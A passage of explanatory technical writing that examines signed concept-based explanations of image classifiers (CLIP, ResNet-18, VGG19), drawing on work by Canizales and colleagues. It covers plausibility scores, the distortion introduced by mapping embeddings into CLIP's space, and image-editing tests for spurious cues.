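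A minus sign marks a concept whose cosine with the embedding is negative. Erasing the concept raises that cosine to zero, so erasing "industrial" from a deer photograph makes the embedding more industrial. If changing the label from "deer" requires this step, the lack of industry supported that label, as the lack of red did for the bunting.

Canizales and colleagues define a signed explanation as fully plausible if all its positive concepts are relevant to the behaviour being explained and all its negative concepts are irrelevant to it. They define it as fully implausible if the reverse holds, and partially plausible otherwise. The caption score for SpLiCE penalised every absent concept. By contrast, this definition may be too lenient, because a negative concept picked at random would usually be irrelevant, as the definition requires.

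Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 on everyday objects and satellite images, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge which concepts were relevant. Explanations for all three models leaned towards the plausible end, but a substantial share were only partially plausible. CLIP had the most plausible explanations, closely followed by ResNet-18, and VGG19 had the fewest. Some of the explanations that applied to the most images were odd. "Fairy" and "coal" each explained CLIP's recognition of farmland, and one set for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea".

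This test measures a concept's relevance to the class, so a positive concept can count as plausible even if it isn't in the picture. With one pair of algorithms, photographs of cars had an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations each, so many that some would probably look strange even if the classifier's decisions had a sensible basis.

### A bad method or a spurious cue

Canizales and colleagues suggest that their explanations can detect spurious reasoning, such as recognising ships by the water around them. But they suspect that VGG19's low plausibility comes from their method. To use CLIP's words on another network, they map its embeddings into CLIP's space with a linear function, erase concepts there and map the result back. The mapping alone can change what an embedding contains, and a concept that it introduces cannot be evidence about how VGG19 classifies. For one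 set of images, a probe for "horns" gave VGG19's embeddings a score of 0.99 before mapping and 0.44 after mapping to CLIP's space and back, with nothing erased. The score for "wings" rose from 0.003 to 0.33. For ResNet-18, the same scores changed much less, from 0.77 to 0.65 and from 0.11 to 0.18.

For abductive explanations, the algorithm assumes that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original prediction, which lets it check one combination instead of all of them. When Canizales and colleagues restored random concepts, the prediction held in 53 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model and behaviour, so some sets that the method reports as sufficient are not. The researchers prove that contrastive explanations do not depend on this assumption, so an implausible contrastive explanation is stronger evidence against a classifier than an implausible abductive one.

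Before attributing an odd concept to the classifier, one would want to check that the unedited explanation reproduces the classifier's output, that translation leaves the concepts intact, and that the odd concept still appears under a different erasure method. "Sausage" might fail the last check because it could be correcting for the overlap between "boat" and "sea", and a different erasure method might need a different correction. "Chimney" may have corrected for "laptop" in a similar way in a SpLiCE list.

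A concept that passes all these checks still needs to be tested by changing the images, because until then it is only a direction in the embedding. If a classifier relies on water to recognise ships, its accuracy should fall on ships in dry dock, and it should mistake some empty harbours for ships. If accuracy holds up, the explanation was wrong about the water, however plausible it looked. The converse test uses a classifier trained on data with a planted cue. If a method explains this classifier with a list of sensible concepts that omits the cue, it has missed the real reason for the classifier's decisions.
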